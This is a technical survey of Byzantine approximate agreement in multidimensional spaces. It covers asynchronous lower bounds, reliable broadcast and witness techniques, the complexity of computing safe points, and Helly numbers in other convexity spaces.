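In a synchronous network, every honest message arrives on time, so a party that holds n − t + k points knows that at most k of them are false. In an asynchronous network, a party can't wait for more than n − t points, since t parties may have crashed. But the t parties it hasn't heard from may be honest and slow, in which case all t Byzantine parties may be among those it did hear from. Constantinescu, Ghinea and colleagues (2024), in *Convex Consensus with Asynchronous Fallback*, describe this as the corrupted parties replacing honest ones.

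A party may therefore hold only n − t points, t of them false, and has to compute its safe area by leaving out t points at a time. By the earlier counting argument, this area is guaranteed to be nonempty if n − t > (d+1)t, that is, if n > (d+2)t. Tolerating one Byzantine party in the plane now requires five parties instead of four. On the line the condition is n > 3t, the limit already given for asynchronous networks.

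### The lower bound

No protocol for approximate agreement works with fewer parties. In an example with four parties in the plane and t = 1, A, B and C start at the corners of a triangle and D is silent. In a synchronous network, D's silence would prove that D is the faulty party, so A, B and C could trust one another and use the whole triangle. In an asynchronous network, D may just be slow and one of the other three may be lying, so A, B and C are in the same position as three parties with one possible liar.

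Vaidya and Garg prove the bound for t = 1 and extend it by simulation, while Mendes treats any t directly by adding a silent group to the simplex construction. Suppose 2 ≤ n ≤ (d+2)t. Up to t parties form the silent group, and the others form between two and d + 1 corner groups of 1 to t members each. The members of each corner group start at one corner of a simplex whose corners are at least 2ε apart. A party in corner group i cannot tell the following runs apart:

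- *Crash run.* The silent group has crashed and everyone else is honest. Termination requires the party to output some point y after a finite time.
- *Liar run for group j*, where j is any other corner group. The members of group j are Byzantine but follow the protocol with corner j as their input. The silent group is honest, starts at corner i, and is so slow that none of its messages arrive in time.
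- *Slow run.* Everyone is honest, and the silent group's messages arrive only after all the other parties have produced their outputs.

The party receives the same messages in each run, so it outputs y in all of them. As in the synchronous proof, convex validity in the liar runs forces y to be corner i. Each corner group therefore outputs its own corner in the slow run, and these outputs are too far apart for approximate agreement.

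The silent group's inputs count as honest in the liar runs, so they could enlarge the hull. Vaidya and Garg disregard them because the party knows nothing about them. Placing them at corner i, which is already in the hull, makes this step exact.

Constantinescu and colleagues show that randomisation does not remove the obstacle. If n ≤ (d+2)t, a protocol that always satisfies convex validity but only has to terminate with a probability that approaches 1 over time still has a run in which honest parties finish at different corners.

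### When two parties see too little in common

With n > (d+2)t, every party can find a safe point. The parties also have to move closer together, which requires their safe areas to overlap. Waiting for n − t points does not ensure an overlap, even if liars cannot send different points to different parties.

Suppose five parties in the plane tolerate one Byzantine party. A and D are at (0, 0), B and E are at (1, 0), and C is Byzantine and tells everyone that it is at (0, 1). Each honest party stops waiting once it has four points. The network delivers E's point late to A and D, and D's point late to B and E.

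| Party | Current point | Points received from | Safe area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | (0, 0) | A, B, C, D | only (0, 0) |
| B and E | (1, 0) | A, B, C, E | only (1, 0) |

No party moves, and the same delays in every later iteration keep the parties apart forever. A and B have only three points in common, those of A, B and C. These points are the corners of a triangle. Leaving out one corner at a time gives three segments with no common point, so the safe area of the three points is empty.

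Two sets of n − t senders out of n may have as few as n − 2t senders in common. The shared points are certain to have a safe area only if n − 2t > (d+1)t, that is, n > (d+3)t. To work with n > (d+2)t, the parties need an exchange that leaves any two of them with n − t points in common.

### Reliable broadcast, witnesses and gather

The exchange starts with reliable broadcast, a method due to Bracha and to Srikanth and Toueg. It works whenever n > 3t, and Mendes describes it as follows:

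1. The sender sends its value to everyone.
2. Each party sends everyone an "echo" of the first value it receives from that sender.
3. A party that receives n − t echoes of the same value sends everyone a "ready" message for it.
4. A party that receives t + 1 ready messages for a value also sends one, if it hasn't yet done so. At least one of those t + 1 messages came from an honest party.
5. A party that receives n − t ready messages for a value accepts it.

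Two different values cannot both receive n − t echoes, for the same reason that they cannot both appear in n − t lists in consistent broadcast. The method also ensures that if one honest party accepts a value, all honest parties eventually do. The n − t ready messages that the first party received include at least t + 1 from honest parties, and these reach everyone and prompt every honest party to send its own ready message. Consistent broadcast, used in the synchronous algorithms, lacks this second property. That property matters here because a party may have to wait for a point that another party has reported, and needs a guarantee that it will arrive.

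The witness technique, which Abraham, Amit and Dolev introduced in 2004 for the one-dimensional problem, adds a second exchange. Each party sends its point by reliable broadcast and waits until it has accepted n − t points. It then reliably broadcasts a report listing those points. The party keeps accepting points, and counts another party as a witness once it has accepted every point in that party's report. It stops when it has n − t witnesses.

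This wait always ends, because every honest party sends a report and all the points in that report eventually reach everyone. Any two honest parties have at least n − 2t ≥ t + 1 witnesses in common, so at least one common witness is honest. Both parties have accepted all n − t points in that witness's report.

In the example with five parties, A now needs four witnesses. At most three can come from A, C and D, so B or E must be a witness, and A must wait for E's point. Likewise, B must wait for D's point. All the honest parties then hold all five points, and their safe area is the whole segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0). If they all move to its midpoint, they agree after one iteration.

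The n − t points that A and B share may differ from those that A and D share. Gather, a related tool that goes back to Canetti and Rabin, ensures that all honest parties hold a common core of n − t points. In the version that Melnyk uses, each party again sends its point by reliable broadcast and sends everyone the set of the first n − t points it accepted. It waits for n − t such sets whose points it has all accepted, merges them, and sends the merged set to everyone. It then waits for n − t merged sets that pass the same check and merges those.

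A counting argument shows why a common core exists. Each of the h honest parties merges at least n − t first sets, of which at least h − t come from honest parties. An honest party's first set is therefore, on average, in the merged sets of at least h − t ≥ t + 1 honest parties, so some honest party's first set is in at least t + 1 of them. Each honest party waits for n − t merged sets and so misses at most t, which means it receives at least one that contains this first set. The n − t points in this first set are the common core, though up to t of them may be false.

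These tools require a lot of communication. Mendes counts on the order of n² messages for one reliable broadcast, and every party makes two such broadcasts in each iteration. *Asynchronous Approximate Agreement with Quadratic Communication* (2024) points out that the witness technique requires at least on the order of n³ bits, because each party must send everyone a list of at least n − t parties. For inputs on the line, the paper replaces the technique with graded consensus, which reduces total communication to the order of n².

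### Mendes and Herlihy's algorithm

Once two parties share n − t points, their safe areas overlap. Because n − t > (d+1)t, the shared points have a non-empty safe area. Any further points a party holds can only enlarge its safe area, by the description in terms of depth. Both parties' safe areas therefore contain the safe area of the shared points.

In Mendes and Herlihy's algorithm, the parties agree on one coordinate at a time. In each iteration for the first coordinate, a party exchanges points by the witness technique, computes its safe area, and finds points in this area with the smallest and largest first coordinates. It then moves to their midpoint, which lies in the safe area because the area is convex. After enough iterations, the parties go on to the second coordinate, and so on.

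Each iteration halves the honest range of the coordinate, by the argument given earlier for the midpoints of overlapping safe intervals on a line.

Every new point lies in the convex hull of the current honest points, so no coordinate's range ever grows, and work on later coordinates cannot undo progress on earlier ones. Unlike the failed coordinate-by-coordinate approach, this method always moves a party's whole point to a place in the safe area, using one coordinate only to choose which place.

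For the outputs to be within a Euclidean distance ε of each other, each coordinate's range has to fall to ε/√d. With three-dimensional inputs, a largest coordinate range of 1 and ε = 0.01, this takes 8 iterations per coordinate, or 24 in total.

The parties choose the number of iterations through a preliminary exchange like the one for synchronous networks, which stops liars from prolonging the run. Each party computes a safe point for each of n − t witness reports. Such a point always exists because a report lists exactly n − t points, at most t of them false. Mendes proves that the spread of these safe points is at least as large as that of the honest starting points, so even the lowest estimate of the number of iterations is enough.

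Each party announces when it has finished its planned iterations for a coordinate, and moves on once it has accepted t + 1 such announcements. After producing its output, a party must keep sending its final point and its reports, because slower parties may still need them to reach the n − t threshold.

### Vaidya and Garg's algorithm

In Vaidya and Garg's algorithm, parties work on all coordinates at once. In each iteration, a party uses the method of Abraham, Amit and Dolev to obtain at least n − t points. For every subset of exactly n − t of these points, it picks one safe point by a fixed rule, and it then moves to the average of the points it picked. Each subset contains at most t false points, so the safe points lie in the honest hull, and so does their average.

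Two honest parties share at least one subset of n − t points, and because the rule is fixed, they pick the same safe point z from it. This pulls the parties together, though the guaranteed pull is weak:

1. The point z is a weighted average of at most n honest points, so one honest party g has a weight of at least 1/n in it.
2. There are at most C(n, n−t) subsets, where C(n, n−t) is the number of ways to choose n − t of n points. So z makes up at least 1/C(n, n−t) of each party's average.
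3. The current point of party g therefore has a weight of at least γ = 1/(n·C(n, n−t)) in both parties' new points.
4. In any coordinate, let the honest values run from L to U and let g's value be v. Both new values then lie between γv + (1 − γ)L and γv + (1 − γ)U, so they differ by at most (1 − γ)(U − L).

The proven contraction factor is thus 1 − 1/(n·C(n, n−t)). With n = 5 and t = 1, this is 1 − 1/25, or 0.96. In the plane, tolerating t = 10 faults requires at least 41 parties. C(41, 31) is about 1.1 billion, so the factor is too close to 1 for the guarantee to have practical value.

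An appendix to the preprint improves this factor to 1 − 1/n². Instead of all subsets, a party can use only the first n − t points that each of its witnesses reported. Any two honest parties share an honest witness, so they still pick a common safe point. The factor improves because each party has at most n witnesses.

Melnyk credits the algorithm with a factor of 1 − 1/n, which is better than the 1 − 1/(n·C(n, n−t)) that Vaidya and Garg prove in both their preprint and their PODC conference paper of the same year. The conference paper omits the appendix on witnesses. These factors are worst-case guarantees, so the algorithm may converge faster.

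Later rules for choosing a safe point also work in asynchronous networks. MidExtremes only needs every two safe areas to overlap, which the witness technique guarantees. BallMidpoint needs one point common to all the safe areas, so Melnyk uses the gather protocol. Every party's safe area then contains the safe area of the common core, and the synchronous proof gives the same factor of 1/√2 whenever n > (d+2)t. Melnyk also gives an attack showing that this factor is tight for the asynchronous version.

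The following table compares how many iterations these guarantees require to shrink the spread 1,000-fold for 41 parties in the plane with t = 10.

| Rule | Proven factor per iteration | Iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Vaidya–Garg, all subsets | 1 − 1/(n·C(n, n−t)) | about 318 billion |
| Vaidya–Garg, witness reports only | 1 − 1/n² | about 11,600 |
| MidExtremes | √(7/8) ≈ 0.935 | 104 |
| Mendes–Herlihy | 1/2, for one coordinate | 20 |
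| BallMidpoint | 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 | 20 |

Vaidya and Garg's algorithm would need 280 iterations if Melnyk's figure of 1 − 1/n held for it. Mendes and Herlihy's algorithm does well here because its number of iterations grows in proportion to d, which is only 2.

### The price of simpler communication

Each iteration of Mendes and Herlihy's algorithm runs two three-step reliable broadcasts in succession, so a party may have to wait for a chain of six messages. The simpler algorithms mentioned earlier, in which parties send only their current points, take one step per iteration. They need n ≥ (d+2)t + 1 in synchronous networks and n ≥ (d+4)t + 1 in asynchronous ones. Vaidya and Garg state that both conditions are necessary and sufficient but only sketch the proofs.

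The numbers follow from requiring any two parties to share at least (d+1)t + 1 points. In a synchronous network, both receive the same points from all the honest parties, of which there are at least n − t. In an asynchronous network, they have at least n − 2t senders in common, but up to t of these may be Byzantine and send them different points, so they are certain to share only n − 3t points.

For t = 10, the smallest numbers of parties without signatures are as follows.

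| Dimension d | Synchronous | Synchronous, single step | Asynchronous | Asynchronous, single step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 51 |
| 2 | 31 | 41 | 41 | 61 |
| 3 | 41 | 51 | 51 | 71 |
| 10 | 111 | 121 | 121 | 141 |
| 100 | 1,011 | 1,021 | 1,021 | 1,041 |

In one dimension, the asynchronous single-step condition is n ≥ 5t + 1, the same number of parties that the original asynchronous protocol of Dolev and colleagues needed. In high dimensions, the extra 2t parties are a small addition to an already large number, so the simpler exchange may well be worth it.

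### Networks of unknown type

A designer may not know whether a network will deliver messages on time. Synchronous protocols tolerate more faults, but according to *Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Asynchronous Fallback*, they become completely insecure as soon as one message arrives late. Blum, Katz and Loss proposed network-agnostic protocols, which must tolerate t_s Byzantine parties if the network is synchronous and t_a if it is not, where t_a ≤ t_s. Even t_a = 0 is useful, because the protocol still works when messages are late, as long as all parties are honest.

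For exact agreement, Constantinescu and colleagues prove that the necessary and sufficient condition is

n > max(ω·t_s, ω·t_a + t_s, 2t_s + t_a),

where ω is the Helly number, d + 1 in d-dimensional space. The first term is the synchronous bound. The second comes from the simplex argument with a silent group, with groups of different sizes. A party must be able to finish without hearing from t_s parties, because in a synchronous network they could all have crashed. If the network is in fact asynchronous, those parties may be slow while one of the ω corner groups, with t_a members each, is lying.

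The third term matters only when ω = 2, as on the line, since 2t_s + t_a is never more than 3t_s. To see why the line needs it, suppose t_s honest parties are at 0 and t_s are at 1, and t_a Byzantine parties tell the first group that they are at 0 and the second that they are at 1. If messages between the two honest groups are delayed, the first group sees only zeros. It has to output 0, because the network might be synchronous and the missing parties might have crashed. The second group has to output 1 for the same reason.

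Their protocol has the parties agree on a common set of n − t_s + k points, which includes every honest point if the network is synchronous. At most k of the points are false in a synchronous network, and at most t_a in an asynchronous one. Each party computes the safe area by leaving out max(k, t_a) points at a time, then picks a point from it by a fixed rule. Agreeing on the common set requires randomness, because deterministic exact agreement is impossible in asynchronous networks. In a purely asynchronous network, the same approach achieves exact agreement whenever n > (d+2)t, so with randomisation the exact and approximate problems have the same limit. The protocol uses digital signatures, but they are necessary only when ω = 2.

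For approximate agreement without randomness, protocols from 2023 required n > (d+1)t_s + t_a, and Constantinescu and colleagues left open whether fewer parties would suffice. In 2026, Ghinea and colleagues proved that they do. The tight condition is n > max((d+1)t_s, (d+1)t_a + t_s) for d > 1, the same as for exact agreement, and n > 2t_s + t_a for d = 1. They attribute the earlier gap to the way parties exchange values rather than to the geometry. Their stronger version of gather controls how many values the honest parties receive, and the usual safe-area argument then works.

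The improvement is large when t_s is near its limit. The table gives the largest t_a that each condition allows for 100 parties in the plane.

| t_s | Largest t_a, 2023 condition | Largest t_a, 2026 condition |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 27 | 18 | 24 |
| 30 | 9 | 23 |
| 33 | 0 | 22 |

For 100 parties with inputs in the plane, a purely asynchronous protocol tolerates at most 24 Byzantine parties, and a purely synchronous one tolerates 33. Under the 2026 condition, a single protocol can tolerate 33 if messages arrive on time and 22 if they do not.

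## Computing a point in the safe area

Helly's theorem guarantees that a safe point exists, but a party still has to find one. With 20 parties and t = 6, the safe area is the intersection of 38,760 convex hulls. Computing a point in it locally can take far longer than exchanging the messages.

### One linear program

Vaidya and Garg write the search as a linear program, a list of linear equations and inequalities that standard solvers handle in time polynomial in its size. The unknowns are the d coordinates of a point z and, for every group of n − t points, one weight for each point in the group. Each group adds three conditions:

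- The weighted sum of the group's points equals z.
- The weights sum to 1.
- No weight is negative.

All groups share the same z, but each has its own weights. In any solution, z is a weighted average of the points in each group, so it lies in every group's convex hull.

With four parties at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2) and t = 1, the program has 14 variables, which are the 12 weights for the four groups of three and the two coordinates of z. Every solution has z = (1/2, 1/2). The group without (0, 0) and the group without (2, 2) each give weight 1/2 to (1, 0) and 1/2 to (0, 1). The other two groups each give weight 3/4 to (0, 0) and 1/4 to (2, 2).

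A party can also use the program to pick a particular safe point. To find the one with the smallest first coordinate, it minimises that coordinate, then breaks ties by fixing its value and minimising the second, and so on. Mendes and Herlihy's rule takes two runs, one to minimise a coordinate and one to maximise it. MidExtremes and BallMidpoint depend on distances, which are not linear, so they need further computation.

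The program has d + C(n, t)·(n − t) variables and C(n, t)·(n − t + d + 1) constraints, where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose the t points to leave out. For n = 20, t = 6 and d = 2, that makes 542,642 variables and 658,920 constraints.

If t is fixed, the program's size is polynomial in n and d, because C(n, t) is at most nᵗ. With t = 1 in the plane, the program has 382 variables for 20 parties and 9,902 for 100 parties. If t grows in proportion to n, the number of groups grows exponentially. For 100 parties in the plane and t = 33, the program has about 2 × 10²⁸ variables.

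In each iteration, Vaidya and Garg's asynchronous algorithm solves one such program for each set of n − t points it considers. With 41 parties in the plane and t = 10, each program has about 931 million variables. Using only the witnesses' reports reduces the number of programs per iteration from as many as 1.1 billion to at most 41, but does not make each program smaller.

### Half-spaces instead of groups

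In low dimensions, a party can avoid listing groups by looking for a point of depth at least t + 1. da Fonseca and Dutta (2026) prove a classical lemma in *Centerpoints with Few Radon Points* that reduces the number of half-spaces to check. If no d + 1 points lie on one hyperplane, the party only has to avoid the open half-spaces that contain at most t points and whose boundary passes through d of the points. Any d points fix one hyperplane with two sides, so there are at most 2·C(n, d) of these half-spaces. Avoiding each one imposes one linear inequality on the d coordinates of z.

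The table compares the two counts.

| d | n | t | Variables in the linear program | Half-spaces, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 6 | 542,642 | 380 |
| 2 | 100 | 33 | about 2 × 10²⁸ | 9,900 |
| 100 | 200 | 1 | 39,900 | about 2 × 10⁵⁹ |
| 100 | 1,011 | 10 | about 3 × 10²⁶ | about 4 × 10¹⁴⁰ |

The linear program is practical to solve when t is small, and the half-space method is practical when d is small. A Byzantine party can violate the lemma's assumption by copying an honest party's point, so an implementation has to handle such cases separately.

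A party can also run an algorithm for centerpoints, since every centerpoint is safe when n > (d+1)t. *No-dimensional Tverberg Partitions Revisited* (2023) credits Jadhav and Mukhopadhyay with a linear-time method for the plane. For higher dimensions, Dutta and Pisula list a randomised algorithm by Chan that takes on the order of nᵈ⁻¹ steps, which is more than 10¹⁸ steps for 111 parties in ten dimensions.

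### Testing a point and finding one

When d is part of the input, even checking a candidate is hard. Teng proved that deciding whether a given point is a centerpoint is coNP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP. *Algorithms for Tolerant Tverberg Partitions* (2013) states this result formally and builds on it. A "no" answer has a short proof: a half-space that contains the candidate and too few of the points. *Regression Depth and Center Points* extends the hardness result to testing whether a point's depth reaches a given bound, which is the test for the safe area. According to *From Ham-Sandwich to Centerpoints* (2026), computing a deepest point is also hard.

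Finding a safe point could still be easier than testing one, because the searcher can choose a point that comes with a proof, such as a Tverberg point. Given the t + 1 groups and the weights that produce the point from each group, anyone can verify its depth in linear time. But in 2013 Vaidya and Garg knew of no polynomial-time algorithm for finding Tverberg points in arbitrary dimension, and *No-dimensional Tverberg-type problems* (2025) still reports none for finding a partition that satisfies Tverberg's theorem. Teng showed that deciding whether a given point is a Tverberg point is NP-complete, but this does not settle how hard it is to find one, since the theorem guarantees that a partition exists.

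The search is easy when there are many more points than the theorem requires. Dutta and Pisula prove that a random split of the points into t + 1 groups is very likely to be a Tverberg partition if n is at least on the order of t²·d·log t. A linear program with one weight per point then finds the common point. For t = 10 and d = 100, t²·d alone is 10,000, while Tverberg's theorem guarantees a partition with 1,011 points.

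### Approximate centerpoints

A protocol can also accept a point of smaller depth. A β-centerpoint is a point of depth at least βn, and it is safe whenever t < βn. An exact centerpoint has β = 1/(d+1). Faster algorithms guarantee only a smaller β, so a protocol that uses them tolerates fewer liars.

Most of these algorithms build on Radon's theorem. Any half-space that contains a Radon point of d + 2 points also contains at least two of those points. If a half-space contains a fraction p of the input points, the Radon point of d + 2 randomly chosen points therefore falls in it with probability at most C(d+2, 2)·p². In the plane this is 6p², so a half-space with 5% of the points contains at most about 1.5% of the Radon points. Taking Radon points of those Radon points reduces this bound to about 0.14%, and another repetition reduces it to about 0.001%.

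The share shrinks only if p is below 2/((d+1)(d+2)), so the guaranteed depth is of order n/d² rather than n/d. Clarkson and colleagues introduced the approach in 1996. *Journey to the Center of the Point Set* (2017) improved its speed and depth with a simpler procedure, which repeatedly adds a Radon point to a list and deletes a random point from it. Da Fonseca and Dutta need fewer Radon points because they guarantee the depth of a single output point, not the whole list.

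Dutta and Pisula get closer to n/d by replacing Radon points with Tverberg points of about log d groups. A half-space that contains such a point must contain at least one sampled point from each group, which is much less likely than containing the two sampled points required for a Radon point. Their guaranteed depth is a constant times n/(d·log d·log log d).

The table gives the published guarantees and the number of parties each method needs to tolerate t = 10. It leaves out logarithmic factors in the running times and an arbitrarily small loss in some of the depths.

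| Method | Guaranteed depth | Running time | Parties, d = 10 | Parties, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact centerpoint (Chan) | n/(d+1) | nᵈ⁻¹ | 111 | 1,011 |
| Clarkson and colleagues | 2n/(3e(d+1)(d+2)) | d⁹ | about 5,380 | about 420,000 |
| Miller and Sheehy (2010), in *Approximate Centerpoints with Proofs* | n/(2(d+1)²) | n to a power of order log d | about 2,420 | about 204,000 |
| *Journey to the Center of the Point Set* | n/(d+2)² | d⁷ | about 1,440 | about 104,000 |
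| da Fonseca and Dutta | n/(4(d+1)(d+2)) | d⁶ | about 5,280 | about 412,000 |
| Dutta and Pisula | order n/(d·log d·log log d) | d⁵·⁵ | constant not stated | constant not stated |

Several running times do not depend on n because the algorithms work on a random sample of the points.

The fast algorithms other than Miller and Sheehy's are randomised and can fail with a small probability, so they guarantee convex validity only with high probability. A party also has no quick general test for a bad result. Miller and Sheehy's method returns a proof of depth that anyone can check in polynomial time. Because it is deterministic, it also gives all honest parties the same output for the same points, as exact agreement requires.

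In 2024 Cherapanamjeri gave a polynomial-time algorithm whose output is close to a point of depth of order n/d, but may not have that depth itself. Convex validity does not allow this error when, for example, the honest inputs lie on a line. Dutta and Pisula also put the number of steps at 2⁸⁰·(d/ε)¹⁶, where ε is here the permitted error, which is too many for practical use.

Exact Radon points need more digits with every repetition, and rounding them raises a similar concern. Da Fonseca and Dutta prove that rounding to a fine enough grid still yields a true β-centerpoint, with a slightly smaller β.

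### Averages that others can check

Dotan and colleagues' 2022 protocol avoids exponential work in the asynchronous problem by replacing the safe area with plain averages and making every party show how it computed its value. It relies on the test for acceptable inputs described earlier.

1. The parties exchange their inputs by the witness technique and accept only inputs that pass the test.
2. Each party removes the two points that are farthest apart, repeats this t times, and averages the rest.
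3. In later rounds, each party averages all the values it has accepted, without removing any. It sends the average together with the values and reports behind it.
4. The receivers check the calculation. They reject a result that does not match, or one based on values that they have not accepted themselves.

A Byzantine party can influence which values enter its average, but it cannot make up the result. By induction, every accepted value lies in the convex hull of the inputs that passed the test. Step 2 removes values to prevent extreme inputs from distorting the parties' estimate of how many rounds they need.

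The averages converge quickly because the lists used to compute any two accepted values share at least n − t entries. At most t entries appear in only one of the two lists, and each list has at least 2t + 1 entries. The two averages therefore differ by at most t/(2t+1) of the current diameter, which is less than half, in any dimension. Local computation consists of comparing distances, averaging and checking lists, and takes polynomial time.

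The protocol achieves this speed while tolerating any t < n/3 Byzantine parties. With 1,000 parties in ten dimensions, that allows 333 Byzantine parties, compared with 83 under the asynchronous bound for convex validity. The tradeoff is a weaker validity condition. Dotan and colleagues show that even if the test accepts everything, each value accepted in the first averaging round is within one honest diameter of some honest input, though it may lie outside the honest hull.

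They also outline a version with ordinary convex validity, in which the parties compute safe points only in the first round and then switch to checked averages. This confines the exponential work to one round but again requires n > (d+2)t. Receivers must also verify the first-round points by repeating the safe-area computation for the lists that other parties send.

### Safe areas over a few values

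For exact agreement in synchronous networks, a 2026 protocol by Dufay and colleagues merges the parties into groups that each act as a single participant, and computes each safe area from only a few group values. In d-dimensional space, the number of values is of order log log n. Since m points have at most 2ᵐ subsets, the size of the linear program then grows only as a power of log n.

The protocol tolerates slightly fewer liars than the full bound allows. For any fixed ε > 0, it requires t < n/(d+1+ε) if the parties know a limit on the length of the inputs in bits, and t < n/(d+2+ε) otherwise. With 1,000 parties in three dimensions and ε = 0.1, it tolerates 243 and 196 liars respectively, compared with 249 under the full bound. The result treats d as a constant. The half-space method already runs in polynomial time in that case, so the protocol improves speed for large n but does not address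 high dimension.

Computing the safe area can involve many groups of points even under a weaker validity condition. Milentijević and Schmid replace each group's convex hull with its minimum enclosing ball, but still define the safe area as the intersection of the balls of all groups of n − t points. When n ≤ (d+1)t, they also include the larger groups, which raises the number of balls from 38,760 to 60,460 for n = 20 and t = 6.

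At full resilience, the known methods for finding a safe point take time exponential in the smaller of d and t. The synchronous exact algorithm does this computation once, and the approximate algorithms do it in every iteration. It remains open whether exponential time is necessary, because the hardness results are about testing a given point or finding the deepest one, while a party needs only some point of depth t + 1.

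## Other notions of convexity and the Helly number

In the proof that the safe area contains a point, only Helly's theorem depends on coordinates or straight lines, so the method extends to values that are not points in space. Constantinescu and colleagues give the example of people choosing a meeting place in a city. The average of their coordinates may lie on private land, so a better model is a graph whose vertices are junctions and whose edges are streets. The meeting place must then be a vertex that lies, in some sense, between the honest people's starting points.

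### Convexity spaces

A convexity space consists of a set V of possible values and a family of subsets of V that count as convex. The family must include V and the empty set, and the intersection of convex sets must be convex. The convex hull of some values is the intersection of all convex sets that contain them.

The Helly number ω is again the smallest h such that a finite family of convex sets has a common value whenever every h of its sets have one. It is also the size of the largest family that has no common value but gains one when any set is removed, like the three sides of a triangle in the plane. If ω = 1, some value lies in every non-empty convex set, and the parties can output it without communicating.

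*Byzantine Approximate Agreement on Graphs* (Nowak and Rybicki, 2019) extends the safe area to convexity spaces. The counting argument from d-dimensional space works with the Helly number ω in place of d + 1. If n > ωt, any ω groups of n − t parties have a party in common, so by the definition of ω the hulls of all groups of n − t parties share a value.

In an asynchronous network, where a party may hold only n − t values, the same count requires n > (ω+1)t.

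### Helly numbers of some spaces

**Boxes.** On the line, the convex sets are intervals and ω = 2. Axis-parallel boxes also have ω = 2, in any number of dimensions. If every two boxes overlap, their intervals in each coordinate overlap in pairs and therefore share a number. Combining these numbers gives a point in all the boxes. When boxes are the convex sets, the hull of a set of points is its bounding box, so convex validity becomes box validity. Because ω does not grow with the dimension, the coordinate method needs no more parties in 100 dimensions than on the line.

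**Integer points.** Suppose the parties must agree on how many vans and how many trucks to buy. The values are then integer points, and a convex set consists of the integer points inside an ordinary convex set. Doignon proved in 1973 that the Helly number ω is 2^d for integer points in d dimensions. According to *Discrete quantitative Helly-type theorems with boxes* (2020), Bell and Scarf found the same result independently.

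The corners of the unit square show that ω is at least 4 in the plane. Any three corners form a convex set, because their triangle contains no other integer point. There are four such sets, and every three of them share a corner, but no corner lies in all four. The same argument with the 2^d corners of the unit cube in d dimensions shows that ω is at least 2^d.

According to *On Helly number for crystals and cut-and-project sets* (2016), the Helly number of a discrete set of points equals the largest number of corners of a polytope (the higher-dimensional counterpart of a polygon) whose corners belong to the set and which contains no other point of the set. Among any 2^d + 1 integer points in d dimensions, two have the same pattern of odd and even coordinates, so the point halfway between them is also an integer point. Such a polytope therefore has at most 2^d corners when the set is the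 integer points, so their Helly number is at most 2^d.

If four parties propose (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and one may be lying, the only safe point under ordinary convexity is (1/2, 1/2). Rounding it to (1, 1) violates convex validity if the party at (1, 1) is the liar, and the same holds for the other corners. Five parties are enough to guarantee a safe integer point. In ten dimensions, tolerating one liar requires 1,025 parties for integer points, compared with 12 for ordinary points. *Helly's Theorem* (2015) also gives Hoffman's formula for mixed values. With d continuous coordinates and k integer ones, ω = (d+1)·2^k. For example, a price combined with a whole number of items has ω = 4.

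Honest-input validity requires every output to be some honest party's input. It corresponds to convex validity in a space where every set is convex. If there are m possible values, the m sets that each leave out one value have no common value, but any m − 1 of them do, so ω = m. The condition n > mt ensures that at least t + 1 parties hold the same value, and at least one of them is honest. With infinitely many possible values, no finite Helly number exists.

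**Trees.** A set of vertices of a tree is convex if it contains the whole path between any two of its vertices. Suppose three convex sets intersect pairwise, and choose one vertex from each pairwise intersection. The three paths between these vertices share a vertex. Each set contains two of the chosen vertices and therefore the path between them, so the shared vertex lies in all three sets. The result extends to larger families by replacing two sets with their intersection, as in the proof of Helly's theorem, so ω = 2. Three parties at different tips of a star can therefore agree on its centre, unlike three parties at the corners of a triangle in the plane.

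**Chordal graphs.** In a graph with cycles, several paths may join two vertices, so a definition of convexity must specify which paths count. Geodesic convexity counts only the shortest paths. Monophonic convexity counts every path without a chord, which is an edge joining two non-consecutive vertices of the path. Nowak and Rybicki use the known result that ω under monophonic convexity is the size of the largest clique, a set of pairwise adjacent vertices. Every subset of a clique is convex, so the subsets that each omit one vertex have no common vertex. Nowak and Rybicki's protocols are for chordal graphs, in which every cycle of four or more vertices has a chord. Trees are chordal graphs with ω = 2.

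The table shows how many Byzantine parties exact agreement can tolerate when n = 100. The asynchronous protocols must use randomness.

| Space | ω | Synchronous, with signatures | Synchronous, without signatures | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, tree, or boxes in any dimension | 2 | 49 | 33 | 33 |
| Plane | 3 | 33 | 33 | 24 |
| Integer points in the plane | 4 | 24 | 24 | 19 |
| Chordal graph with a largest clique of 5 | 5 | 19 | 19 | 16 |
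| Integer points in three dimensions | 8 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Honest-input validity with 10 possible values | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

### Where the thresholds are necessary

In a synchronous network, exact agreement is possible with signatures when t < n/ω and without them when t < n/max(3, ω). Nowak and Rybicki proved that t < n/ω is necessary for convex geometries, the spaces in which every convex set is the hull of its corners. This class excludes ordinary d-dimensional space, because the whole space is convex but has no corners.

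Constantinescu and colleagues removed the restriction in 2024 by generalising the simplex argument. Take ω convex sets C₁, …, C_ω that have no common value, though any ω − 1 of them do. If n ≤ ωt, the parties can form ω groups of at most t members. (If there are fewer than ω parties, a smaller family of sets works.) The members of group i start with a value that lies in every set other than Cᵢ, so all inputs outside group j lie in Cⱼ. Group j may be lying, so every party outside it must output a value in Cⱼ. A party in group i must therefore output a value that lies in every set other than Cᵢ. Parties in different groups cannot output the same value, because it would lie in all the sets.

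Adding a silent group to the same argument shows that t < n/(ω+1) is necessary in asynchronous networks. Nowak and Rybicki had also published an asynchronous bound based on the Carathéodory number, the smallest c such that any value in a hull lies in the hull of at most c of the given values. Constantinescu and colleagues found an error in its proof and showed that the threshold depends only on ω. For example, boxes in ten dimensions have a Carathéodory number of at least 10, so the mistaken bound would require more than 11t parties, while 3t + 1 are enough.

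These arguments rule out exact agreement but not always approximate agreement, because in a graph the conflicting values may be neighbours. Ghinea and Liu-Zhang therefore list the thresholds based on ω as necessary for approximate agreement only in d-dimensional space and on trees.

### Why a non-empty safe area is not enough on a graph

Approximate agreement on a graph requires any two honest outputs to be equal or neighbouring vertices. In Nowak and Rybicki's algorithm for trees, each party moves to the centre of its safe area, breaking ties by a fixed order. If the honest values are at most k steps apart, one iteration reduces this to at most k/2 + 1. For n > 3t, the parties finish after about log₂ D asynchronous rounds, where D is the diameter of the tree.

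A ring of four vertices has no such centre. Its largest clique is a pair of neighbours, so ω = 2, and n > 3t guarantees that the safe areas are non-empty and overlap. But the hull of two opposite vertices is the whole ring, and all four vertices are equivalent.

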